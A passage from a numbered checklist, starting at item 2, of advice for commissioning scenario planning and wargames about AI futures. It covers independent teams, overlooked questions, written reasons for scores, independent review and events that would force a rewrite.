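2. Ask for the axes from two teams that haven't seen each other's work, with at least one team from outside AI policy.
3. Add the questions that published AI sets leave fixed, such as cheap training, a leader outside the United States and agreements between companies.
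4. Require a written reason for every low score and every rejected combination.
5. Have the contractor test the plan against all the surviving combinations, one line each, before writing any stories.
6. Reserve one story for a future that an expert would bet against but can't rule out.
7. For a wargame, pay for a second design before paying for more runs of the first.
8. Agree on the events that would force a rewrite. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
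9. Keep a tenth of the budget for someone who had no part in the work to look for what is missing.
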